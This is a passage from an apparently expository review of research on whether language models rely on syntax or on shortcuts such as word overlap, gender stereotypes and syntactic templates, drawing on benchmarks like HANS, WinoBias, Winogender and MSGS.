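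In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence in random order, then fine-tuned it on normal sentences. Its accuracy was only 3.3 percentage points lower on average than after normal pretraining. Even on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share many words but may differ in meaning, it scored 90%, compared with 94% for the normally pretrained model. A version with no information about word positions in either pretraining or fine-tuning scored 57%.

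PAWS therefore requires word order, but a model can learn most of what it needs during fine-tuning. The small loss on the other tasks suggests that knowing which words tend to occur together is enough for most examples. This is evidence about the tests as much as about the models, because a model may not use syntax when it can pass a test without it.

### Subject-verb agreement and minimal pairs

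Other tests require grammar more directly. In English, a verb agrees with its subject even if another noun stands between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million examples of subject-verb agreement from Wikipedia. They trained an LSTM, a type of network that reads one word at a time, to predict from the preceding words whether the verb would be singular or plural.

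The network was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, but most cases were easy. Even a network that saw only the nouns, in order, was wrong in just 4.2%. The useful cases contain attractors, nouns between the subject and verb that differ from the subject in number, like "cabinet" in the example. With four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6%, while the noun-only network's reached 84%, far worse than chance, so the full network had learned something about sentence structure beyond the sequence of nouns. It still depended heavily on small words such as "that". When a clause with an attractor lacked such a word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are", the error rate was 25%.

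Linzen and colleagues had trained this network specifically to predict the number of the verb. An LSTM they trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases, so they concluded that next-word prediction was not enough to learn agreement. A 2018 study, described in the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), contradicted that conclusion by finding that LSTMs trained only on next-word prediction were highly accurate at agreement in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian.

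*BLiMP* (2019), the test that Agarwal and colleagues compared with probes, extends this approach to 12 areas of English grammar. It uses minimal pairs, each made up of an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ as little as possible. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Craig explored that grocery store" and "Craig explored that grocery stores". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing gets 50%. The model needs no fine-tuning, so a training set like MNLI cannot introduce a shortcut.

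BLiMP's sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes them for having little structural variety and implausible meanings. Some pairs, like the one about Craig, also depend only on words that are close together, so a high average score may come mostly from easy cases, as it may with agreement.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

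BERT passes subject-verb agreement tests but fails HANS. McCoy and colleagues point out that a 2019 study by Goldberg found strong agreement results for the same version of BERT that got 0% on HANS examples with swapped subjects and objects. Choosing the right verb form requires distinguishing the subject from other nouns. BERT could do this, but did not use the distinction to decide whether "The lawyer saw the doctor" follows from "The doctor saw the lawyer". Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) edited BERT's representations in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* and found that BERT uses clause boundaries when it chooses a verb, which supports the claim that it can distinguish the subject.

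Pretraining directly rewards the skill needed for the agreement test, because a model that identifies the subject can predict the verb better. But pretraining doesn't teach BERT what the labels in an NLI task mean. BERT has to learn from MNLI that "yes" depends on who did what to whom, and in MNLI the number of shared words is usually enough to predict the label.

Results from the 100 copies of BERT support this explanation. The copies all began with the same pretrained knowledge of grammar, yet their accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66%, so the difference must have arisen in fine-tuning. BERT also did well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added similar examples to its training data, so its original failure was not caused by a limit on what it could learn.

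### How newer models do

BERT still shows the original failure when fine-tuned in the usual way. In *UNMASK* (2026), which tests a method for finding shortcuts, BERT fine-tuned this way scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where the overlap heuristic is wrong.

Large models usually receive instructions and examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports HANS scores for a model with 530 billion parameters. It scored 51.6% with no examples, then 60.0% and 73.2% with progressively more. Half of the pairs in HANS have the answer "no", so a model that scores 73.2% overall must get at least 46% of those right, even if it makes no mistakes on the others. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, stayed near 50% however many examples it received.

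Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, which did poorly on HANS with no examples and much better with a few. The larger models did best. The team tested the models before the additional training that turns them into assistants, so the poor results without examples may partly reflect trouble understanding the task. They also examined 40 MNLI errors by the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found that all involved ambiguous sentences. On ANLI, a later test built from examples that fooled the best models of the time, no model scored above 70%.

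Scores on grammatical tests also rise with model size. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tested the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same text. It used 29 grammatical tasks in which guessing gets 50%. One task is to continue "The author near the senators" with "is" rather than "are". Average accuracy rose from 62% for the smallest model, at 14 million parameters, to 86% at 410 million and 89% at 6.9 billion.

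Models trained only to predict words therefore no longer do worse than chance on difficult agreement sentences, and large models given a few examples no longer answer "yes" to almost every pair with shared words. It is less clear how well the leading models of 2025 and 2026 do on HANS, because developers rarely publish NLI scores for large models. BERT's score of 0% doesn't show how well they would do.

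Overlap still seems to matter in less familiar material. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested large models, including the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on NLI pairs that contain metaphors. Accuracy tended to be lower when the sentences were longer and shared less wording. The paper measured overlap by counting the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, and this number also tends to grow with length. It is therefore hard to tell whether length or overlap affected accuracy, or whether the pairs with less overlap were more difficult for other reasons.

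### What the scores leave open

A low score on HANS shows that a model fails to apply the grammar, but not which rule it follows instead. The second sentence in every HANS pair uses only words from the first, so the test varies the grammar but not the overlap. A model that answered "yes" to any short, simple pair would therefore get the same scores as one that matches words. Showing that overlap is the cue requires changing the overlap while keeping the right answer the same. McCoy and colleagues mention a 2018 test by Naik and colleagues that did this by adding "and true is true" to the second sentence, and that test also found evidence of word-matching.

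BERT's detailed results do not fit any of the three heuristics exactly. Neither "The doctor resigned" nor "The lawyer danced" follows from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced". BERT recognized this about half the time for the first clause but never for the second. It may have learned not to infer the clause right after "if" without learning what "if" means. Unfamiliar constructions could explain some of the other errors, as in Joshi, Pan and He's tests of RoBERTa.

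A high score is ambiguous too. Madaan and colleagues took the examples in their prompts from the same datasets as the test questions, so a prompt for HANS included HANS pairs. A model that does better after seeing them may have learned to use grammar, or may have learned only that "yes" is often wrong for this kind of sentence.

HANS and BLiMP have also been public for years, so they may be in the training data of newer models. To check, Madaan and colleagues looked for strings of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared in both a test example and the pretraining text of two Llama-style models they had trained. They found almost none for HANS. But most of the second sentences in HANS are shorter than eight words, and a template copied with different nouns and verbs would not match. Like Elazar's method, the check requires access to the training text.

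## Test sentences that set gender stereotypes against grammar

A gender stereotype can suggest a different answer from the grammar, just as shared words can in HANS. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", only the physician, of the two people, can be "him", because English would require "himself" if the secretary were talking to himself. The pronoun "her" would also have to refer to the physician, but a model that associates secretaries with women might choose the secretary. Coreference resolution is the task of working out who or what a pronoun refers to.

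### WinoBias

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias, a challenge set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. They used US labor statistics to classify the occupations as male or female. Women's share ranged from 2% of carpenters to 95% of secretaries. In half of the sentences, called Type 2, grammar alone determines whom the pronoun refers to, as in the example above. The other half, Type 1, require knowledge of the world. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", "she" could grammatically be either person, but a physician with too many clients has a reason to hire someone.

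Each sentence has one version with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun. The pronoun matches the majority gender in the occupation of the person it refers to in the pro-stereotypical version, but not in the anti-stereotypical version. It refers to the same person in both, so a system that ignores the stereotype should do equally well on them.

Zhao and colleagues tested three coreference systems: one that followed hand-written rules, one that learned how to weigh hand-designed features, and a neural network. The table gives F1 scores:

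| System | Knowledge sentences, pro / anti | Gap | Grammar sentences, pro / anti | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 72.0 / 37.5 | 34.5 | 47.8 / 26.6 | 21.2 |
| Features | 62.9 / 58.3 | 4.6 | 68.5 / 57.8 | 10.7 |
| Neural network | 74.9 / 47.7 | 27.2 | 88.6 / 77.3 | 11.3 |

The neural network used some grammar, since it scored 77.3 on grammar sentences even when the stereotype pointed to the wrong person. But the stereotype still lowered its score by 11 points in sentences where gender should not matter. The feature-based system had a larger gap on grammar sentences than on knowledge sentences, so a clear grammatical answer does not always stop the stereotype from affecting a system's answers.

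The effect was much smaller in ordinary text. The neural network's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9 when the team swapped the genders of everyone in OntoNotes, the collection of texts it had been trained on. Ordinary passages usually contain other evidence about which person a pronoun refers to. WinoBias removes most of that evidence, so its gaps show how a system handles hard cases rather than how often it errs in practice.

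### Winogender

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), which shares its main title with the WinoBias paper, introduced a similar test called Winogender. Each of its 720 sentences mentions one person by occupation and one other person. For example, "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger" continues with either "even though she knew it was too late" or "even though she was already dead". "She" refers to the paramedic in the first version and the passenger in the second, though the grammatical structure is almost the same. Winogender therefore mostly tests stereotypes against common sense, and only WinoBias has a separate group of sentences in which grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to.

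Winogender has other advantages. It includes "they" as well as "he" and "she", and its sentences vary more in structure. Rudinger and colleagues also had ten crowd workers interpret each sentence, and 94.9% of the answers matched the intended ones.

In these test sentences, changing "he" to "she" never changes the right answer, but it changed a rule-based system's answer in 68% of sentence pairs, a statistical system's in 28% and a neural system's in 13%. The neural system changed its answer least often but was still often wrong, because it chose the person with the occupation for 87% of male pronouns and 80% of female ones, when that person was the right answer only half of the time.

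The systems also exaggerated the gender imbalance in the statistics. Women were 38.5% of US managers and about 5% of the managers mentioned in a large collection of web news, but none of the three systems linked "she" to a manager. A system that must pick one answer can choose the more common gender every time.

### When the grammar allows both answers

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used sentences in which the pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late for the morning shift". They wrote 15 of these and made four versions of each by swapping the two occupations and switching between "he" and "she". A model that always chose the subject, or always chose the person with less authority, would give the same answer for both pronouns, so an answer that changed with the pronoun would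 have to be based on gender.

The team tested four unnamed models from 2023 three times on each of the 60 sentences. With "she", the models were on average 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation. With "he", they were 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one. Only 5% of the models' answers mentioned the ambiguity. When the team asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead, three of the models answered yes in 64% to 85% of cases, and the fourth in 26%.

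About a fifth of the explanations were based on grammar, and these were wrong because the grammar allowed both readings. In one sentence about a teaching assistant and a professor, a model took "he" to mean the professor and "she" to mean the assistant, and both times explained that the pronoun refers to the closest noun. Other explanations were based on context, and roughly 5% to 15% were openly based on gender, such as a claim that the nurse was the only female person in the sentence.

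When the team added names, as in "John, the nurse, phoned Mary, the doctor", the models matched the pronoun to the right person 97% to 99% of the time. They could therefore ignore the occupational stereotype when they had better evidence. But the names identify the right person by gender, so this check does not show what the models would do when only grammar identifies that person.

### Why a guess differs from overriding grammar

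In an ambiguous sentence, occupation statistics are real evidence. In the figures behind WinoBias, 90% of nurses and 38% of physicians are women. If the nurse and the physician are equally likely to have been late, then

P(nurse | "she") = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.38) ≈ 0.70

P(physician | "he") = 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.10) ≈ 0.86

Someone forced to guess would be right most often by choosing the nurse for every "she" and the physician for every "he". The skew that Kotek and colleagues found therefore does not show that the models misread the grammar. The problem is that the models presented a guess with a 70% chance of being right as a fact. For "she", that guess would be wrong about 30% of the time, and every mistake would be about a female physician.

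When grammar rules out one of the two people, the probability that the pronoun refers to that person is zero, whatever the statistics. If a model still chooses the secretary for "her" in the opening example, no fact about secretaries can justify the error. Only errors of this kind support the claim that models fail to rely on syntax. WinoBias's knowledge sentences are an intermediate case, because the context makes one person much more likely without ruling out the other.

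### Missing information and selection bias

Some sentences, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager", give no evidence about gender. Either "he" or "she" would fit, and the year should make no difference. But McMilin (2022) found in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* that BERT and RoBERTa gave female pronouns a higher probability the later the year was.

McMilin attributes this to selection bias, a distortion caused by which cases enter a dataset. Suppose equal numbers of men and women lived in 1850 and in 2000, and an encyclopedia covers 4 in every 1,000 men from both periods, but only 1 in every 1,000 women from 1850 and 3 in every 1,000 from 2000. Women then make up 20% of the biographies from 1850 and 43% of those from 2000. The date therefore predicts gender in the encyclopedia but not in the population.

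In McMilin's diagram, W is the date, G is gender, and S = 1 means that a text entered the training data:

W → S ← G

The date and gender are unrelated overall but become related among cases where S = 1, the only cases a model is trained on. If X is the text and Y is the pronoun, the model learns P(Y | X, S = 1) instead of P(Y | X).

This differs from an ordinary shortcut, where the intended rule is available but harder to learn, because here no intended rule exists and the model uses the date as a last resort. If that is right, the date should no longer affect the pronoun once the sentence specifies the person's gender. McMilin (2024) tested this in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* by adding "man" and "woman" to Winogender sentences. In "The doctor told the woman that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the meaning calls for "she". Switching between an early and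 a late date changed RoBERTa-large's probability for female pronouns by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points when "patient" replaced "woman".

The size of this change can therefore help detect sentences that do not determine which pronoun is correct. Using a cutoff of 0.5 points, McMilin sorted the sentences with about 84% accuracy for RoBERTa-large and an early version of GPT-3.5, but only 60% for GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. Across a thousandfold range of sizes, larger models were not clearly less affected by dates.

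These results are stronger evidence that missing information is linked to irrelevant cues than that selection bias causes the link. Older texts also used "he" for people in general, which could produce a similar trend over time even if writers had written about men and women equally.

### Results for newer models

Kapoor and Narayanan tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on WinoBias in *Quantifying ChatGPT's gender bias*, a post in the newsletter AI Snake Oil. GPT-4 answered 26% of the anti-stereotypical questions and 8% of the stereotypical ones incorrectly. GPT-3.5 missed 34% and 12%, respectively.

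Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, ran WinoBias on five open models from 2024 and 2025. They asked each model to reason step by step, and also tested sentences with mistakes that learners of English often make, such as wrong prepositions and verb forms. The last column gives the gap when these mistakes affected about 30% of the words:

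| Model | Pro-stereotypical accuracy | Anti-stereotypical accuracy | Gap | Gap with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 59.8% | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.7% | 70.7% | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 94.7% | 78.7% | 16.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.3% | 83.9% | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7 | 12.2 |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the gap shrinks as the models get larger. All five models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, which may have smaller gaps. The averages combine grammar and knowledge sentences, so they do not show how often a model went against the grammar.

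In one example, Mistral Small followed a gender stereotype over grammar. It correctly answered that "him" refers to the housekeeper in "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him". With mistakes added to the sentence, it chose the carpenter in 8 of 10 attempts and explained that "housekeeper" typically refers to a woman. With "her" and the same mistakes, it chose the housekeeper all 10 times, so the sentence was still readable.

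These mistakes lowered accuracy by an average of 9.8 points in the anti-stereotypical version and 4.8 in the other. If the mistakes had made the models guess at random, accuracy would have fallen about equally in both. The gap was wider for wrong prepositions alone, which lowered accuracy by 12.4 and 4.1 points respectively. Prepositions help show how the parts of a sentence relate, so this suggests that models fall back on the stereotype when the structure is harder to read.

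### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

The models in the table showed gaps even though they reasoned before answering, but Marcuzzi and colleagues did not test them without reasoning. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on questions about gender where the right answer was always that the text doesn't give enough information. The results were mixed. Reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 43% to 76% on BBQ, a test of stereotypes in question answering, but lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy from 78% to 69% on StereoSet, another stereotype test.

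Reasoning can matter more for a model trained to use it. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that a small model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 97.1% of ambiguous BBQ questions about gender with reasoning and 27.6% without. Its accuracy without reasoning was also low on questions about other social groups, so preventing it from reasoning as it was trained to may have hurt its performance generally. Neither study used sentences in which grammar determines who a pronoun refers to.

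A model can favor women in decisions and still use stereotypes to interpret pronouns. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested five models on WinoBias, and none did better on the anti-stereotypical sentences than on the others, as they would if reasoning caused overcorrection. But all five favored women over men when choosing who should receive a benefit or opportunity. GenderBench, a set of tests for gender bias, likewise found equal treatment or a preference for women in several kinds of writing and decisions.

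In what looks like a clearer case of overcorrection, language models may be repeating a memorized answer rather than avoiding a stereotype. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the injured boy because "he's my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that language models have given this answer even when the text stressed that the surgeon was male. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on well-known riddles and on lookalike questions with straightforward answers. Accuracy was 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the lookalikes. Models did worse on a lookalike when they had memorized the original riddle better.

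### Limits of the tests

WinoBias has been public since 2018, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought it was probably in the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models still showed a large gap, though exposure to the test may have made it smaller than it would be on new sentences. Kotek and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their own sentences, but they wrote only 15, all of them ambiguous.

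Scores can also depend on wording that has nothing to do with gender. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reports that adding an adjective before the occupation, or a clause after the people, changed which of two models looked more biased on Winogender. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) replaced the pronouns in similar sentences with blanks for models to fill. Adding another sentence as context shifted the choice of pronoun in every model. This sensitivity makes a single score unreliable, but it does not explain WinoBias's gap, because the two versions of each sentence differ only in the pronoun.

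A model that appears unbiased on one test may still show bias on another. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 16 reward models, which score other models' answers during training. Six showed no measurable gender bias on Winogender, but three of those preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

WinoBias also assumes that models' stereotypes follow employment statistics. It classes accountants as female because 61% of them were women. But *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) found that eight of ten open models preferred "he" for accountants when given no context. If a model associates accountants with men, WinoBias counts some of its stereotyped answers as anti-stereotypical, which makes the gap look smaller.

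Most of these tests compare only "he" and "she". *WinoPron* (2024), a revised version of Winogender, adds other pronouns and tests forms such as "he" and "him" separately. The models it tested had more trouble with rarer pronouns and with object forms such as "him". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that none of 22 models produced neopronouns, such as "xe", unless the prompt already contained them. In *ProText* (2026), which uses longer texts, models added gender that the original did not mention, using "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors.

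Evidence from other languages is limited. *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini prompts in Italian that paired two jobs. When the pronoun was "she", Gemini always chose the assistant over the manager. Languages that mark gender on articles and nouns could provide a stricter test, because their grammar can contradict the stereotype about an occupation. *GRUFF* (2026) extends pronoun tests to German, where "die Ärztin" can only mean a female doctor.

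## Training experiments that plant a misleading cue

Researchers can use test sentences to see how a finished model behaves, but they rarely know which cues appeared in its training data or how often those cues failed. They can control both by writing the training data themselves. They choose an intended rule and a cue, fine-tune a model on examples where the two always agree, and then test it on examples where the two disagree. The experiment with the stars and moons worked this way, and Feder and colleagues planted gender and race cues when they tested CausaLM.

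In the simplified task below, the intended rule is to answer "yes" if the main verb ends in "-ing". The cue is the word "the".

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cats that eat mice are purring. | Yes | Yes | Training, labeled "yes" |
| Cats that are eating mice purr. | No | No | Training, labeled "no" |
| Cats that eat mice are purring. | Yes | No | Test |
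| The cats that are eating mice purr. | No | Yes | Test |

Both rules fit the training sentences perfectly, so the test measures a model's preference between them, which researchers call an inductive bias. In the test, a model that learned the grammatical rule answers "yes" and then "no", while a model that learned to look for "the" gives the opposite answers.

### How much text a model needs before it prefers grammar

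Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks of this kind and named the collection MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set). Each task pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features:

- Linguistic: the main verb ends in "-ing"; the sentence has an adjective; it has an irregular past tense, such as "slept"; or it is built like "Sue is eager to sleep" and not like "Sue is likely to sleep". The last two sentences look alike, but "eager" describes Sue and "likely" describes the whole event.
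- Surface: the sentence contains "the"; it begins with "the"; "the" comes before "a"; it is longer than a set number of words; or it Capitalizes Every Word.

The training and test sentences used different templates and different irregular verbs, so a model could not succeed by memorizing either.

The team scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the answers that follow from the grammatical rule. A score of 1 means the model always followed the grammar, −1 means it always followed the surface feature, and 0 means it favored neither. If a model follows the grammar in the same share a of "yes" sentences and "no" sentences, its score is 2a − 1, so a score of 0.5 means it followed the grammar 75% of the time.

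Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They first fine-tuned every model on each feature without a competing cue. Most did almost perfectly, but the models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words had trouble with adjectives and with the difference between "eager" and "likely". The team left out the results of any model that failed these checks.

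When the two features competed, the models trained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base favored the grammatical feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. The other models could recognize a main verb but usually did not rely on it, which fits the explanation of why BERT handles agreement but fails HANS.

Real datasets usually contain some evidence against a cue. To imitate this, the team replaced a small share of the training sentences with counterexamples, in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the grammar:

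| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which grammar overtook the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is 10 sentences. That was enough for RoBERTa-base to choose irregular past tenses over capitalization, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 to do so reliably.

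Some surface features influenced the models more than others. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but relied far more on capitalization than on grammar. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the", even though the word predicted the label perfectly.

RoBERTa-base's preference for grammar may be partly due to the variety of its pretraining text, not just the amount. It was the only model pretrained on more than a billion words, but its text also included news and web pages, while the other models saw only Wikipedia and self-published books. The sentences in MSGS are also artificial, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". Warstadt and colleagues note that models like RoBERTa-base still use shortcuts in NLI, and suggest that this is because NLI requires a mix of syntax, meaning and knowledge of the world, which is harder to learn than any feature in MSGS.

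Models trained on little text can also learn a feature without relying on it when another feature competes. *Mini Minds* (2023) tested small models from BabyLM, a competition for models with limited training text, on 11 MSGS tasks. Nearly all scored above 0.9 on tasks with only one feature to learn, but lower when two features competed.

### Predicting which feature wins

The amount of pretraining is a poor predictor of which cue a model will follow in a given task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the choice depends on how easily a classifier can extract each feature from the model's representations and how often the training data contain the cue without the intended feature. Only these examples are evidence against relying on the cue.

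To measure how easy a feature is to extract, they train a classifier on a small block of labeled examples and record its loss on the next block, in bits. They then add that block to the training data, train again, and continue to the end of the dataset. The total is the feature's minimum description length, or MDL:

MDL = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of example i before training on that example. A classifier that learns a feature after a few examples soon has almost no loss, so an easy feature has a low MDL. The ratio MDL(cue)/MDL(intended feature) is above 1 when the intended feature is easier than the cue. The idea resembles Marty and colleagues' account of learning as compression, but MDL here measures how hard a feature is for a particular model to learn.

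Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2. The intended rule varied in difficulty:

| Intended rule | MDL of the cue (thousand bits) | MDL of the rule (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| It begins with the same number twice | 0.42 | 176 |
| Two neighboring numbers are the same | 0.37 | 242 |
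| The first and last numbers are the same | 0.37 | 398 |

When the rule was as easy as the cue, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the cue. But the network kept following the cue, even when a large part of the data contradicted it, if the rule was to compare the first and last numbers.

The team then fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT and Google's T5, to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. The experiments used 20 pairs, each made up of a grammatical rule and a cue. In one pair, the rule was that "ever" needs a negation in the right place, and the cue was the presence of a negation anywhere in the sentence. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and contains a negation. "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains one but is ungrammatical, because "not" applies only to "wrong". A model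 that relies only on the presence of a negation accepts both sentences.

For each pair, the team found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to become almost perfect, and compared it with the ratio of the two MDLs. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, so the easier the grammatical rule was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. When the rule was easier than the cue, models learned it without any counterexamples. Both models could learn every rule when no cue competed with it.

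The difficulty of the grammatical rule alone was a worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.44 for BERT. This may help explain why probe results did not predict grammar scores in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. A probe measures how well a model encodes one feature, but which feature the model uses depends on the other features available.

Part of the correlation may come from how the team measured difficulty. Natural sentences that follow the rule but lack the cue are hard to write, so the team trained the classifier to separate sentences with both features from sentences with only the cue. Counterexamples teach a model the same distinction, so a distinction that is hard for the classifier should also take more counterexamples to learn. On the number sequences, where the team could measure difficulty both ways, the results were similar. Lovering and colleagues also note that they have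 not shown a causal link. One test would be to use extra training to make a feature easier to extract, then see whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the hypothesis to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it the right ones, and found the same kind of bias.

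Two features can also compete when neither is a rule of grammar. If all the computer code in a training set contains Spanish text and all the prose is in English, a classifier meant to distinguish code from prose can succeed by recognizing the language. After fine-tuning on such data, the small model Qwen3-1.7B sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. In contests among 37 features, a single strength number for each feature predicted the winner of about 92% of pairs, much as ratings predict the winners of chess games. Language was among the strong features, and the presence of false claims was among the weak ones. But the strengths in fine-tuning matched those for probes only moderately, so a probe is an imperfect guide to which feature fine-tuning will select.

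### When syntax itself is the shortcut

In MSGS, grammar was the intended rule and a surface feature was the shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) reversed the roles and asked whether a model can use a sentence's structure as a shortcut to the answer.

The researchers describe sentence structure with syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in the training data. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. The common templates vary between kinds of text, such as news stories, and Shaib told MIT that a model learns this structure along with the meaning of the words. A template t is a possible cue for a domain d, or subject area, when it is much more common in that domain than in the data as a whole, that is, when P(t | d) is much larger than P(t). If geography questions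 usually share a template, a model might respond to any question with that template by naming a country, regardless of the question's meaning.

To find out what a model relies on, the team tests five variants of each prompt:

| Variant | Example | Keeps the template? | Keeps the meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
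| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Yes | No |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Yes | No |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | No | Yes |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" cannot be responding to the meaning, because the sentence has none. But it may simply have memorized that Paris goes with France. Each variant therefore has two versions. The in-domain version uses a template that the model has learned for this kind of fact, and the cross-domain version uses a template from another kind. Combining the variants with the two versions separates four possibilities:

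| What the model relies on | Exact and synonym | Antonym and disfluent | With another domain's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | High | Low | No change |
| A memorized pair, such as Paris and France | High | High | No change |
| The words of the prompt | High | Low | Accuracy falls |
| The syntactic template | High | High | Accuracy falls |

### Planting the templates

Shaib and colleagues took facts from a dataset based on Wikipedia. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. They gave each relation its own template and avoided wording that would reveal the relation. For countries, the model learned to complete "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" with "France". The training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 relations in four domains: places, people, organizations and creative works.

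They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on this data. The scores below are the share of correct answers from the versions with instruction training:

| Variant | 7B, own template | 7B, another domain's | 13B, own template | 13B, another domain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
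| Disfluent | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Accuracy on the exact wording fell by 41 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 54 in the 13-billion one when the template came from another domain. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, fell from 0.93 to 0.42, so using a larger model did not prevent the drop. Versions without instruction training gave similar results. All the models had learned the facts, but they often failed to produce them when the sentence structure was unfamiliar for that kind of fact.

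Substituting antonyms barely lowered accuracy when the template stayed the same. Paraphrases, which keep the meaning, lowered it more. The contrast was largest in the smallest model, which scored 0.90 on antonyms and 0.53 on paraphrases. These results would be hard to explain if the models were answering mainly from the meaning.

However, the results on disfluent prompts do not fit the explanation that the cue is a sequence of parts of speech. These prompts keep that sequence, yet the models got only 13% to 24% of them right in-domain. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the models had adapted to well-formed sentences. Another possibility is that the models relied partly on small words. The antonym version of the country template, "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with", keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original. The disfluent version, "operates bleakly frozen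 to squeeze every purple happiness under", keeps only "to". Under the team's scheme, high scores on antonyms and low scores on disfluent prompts place the models somewhere between relying on words and relying on templates.

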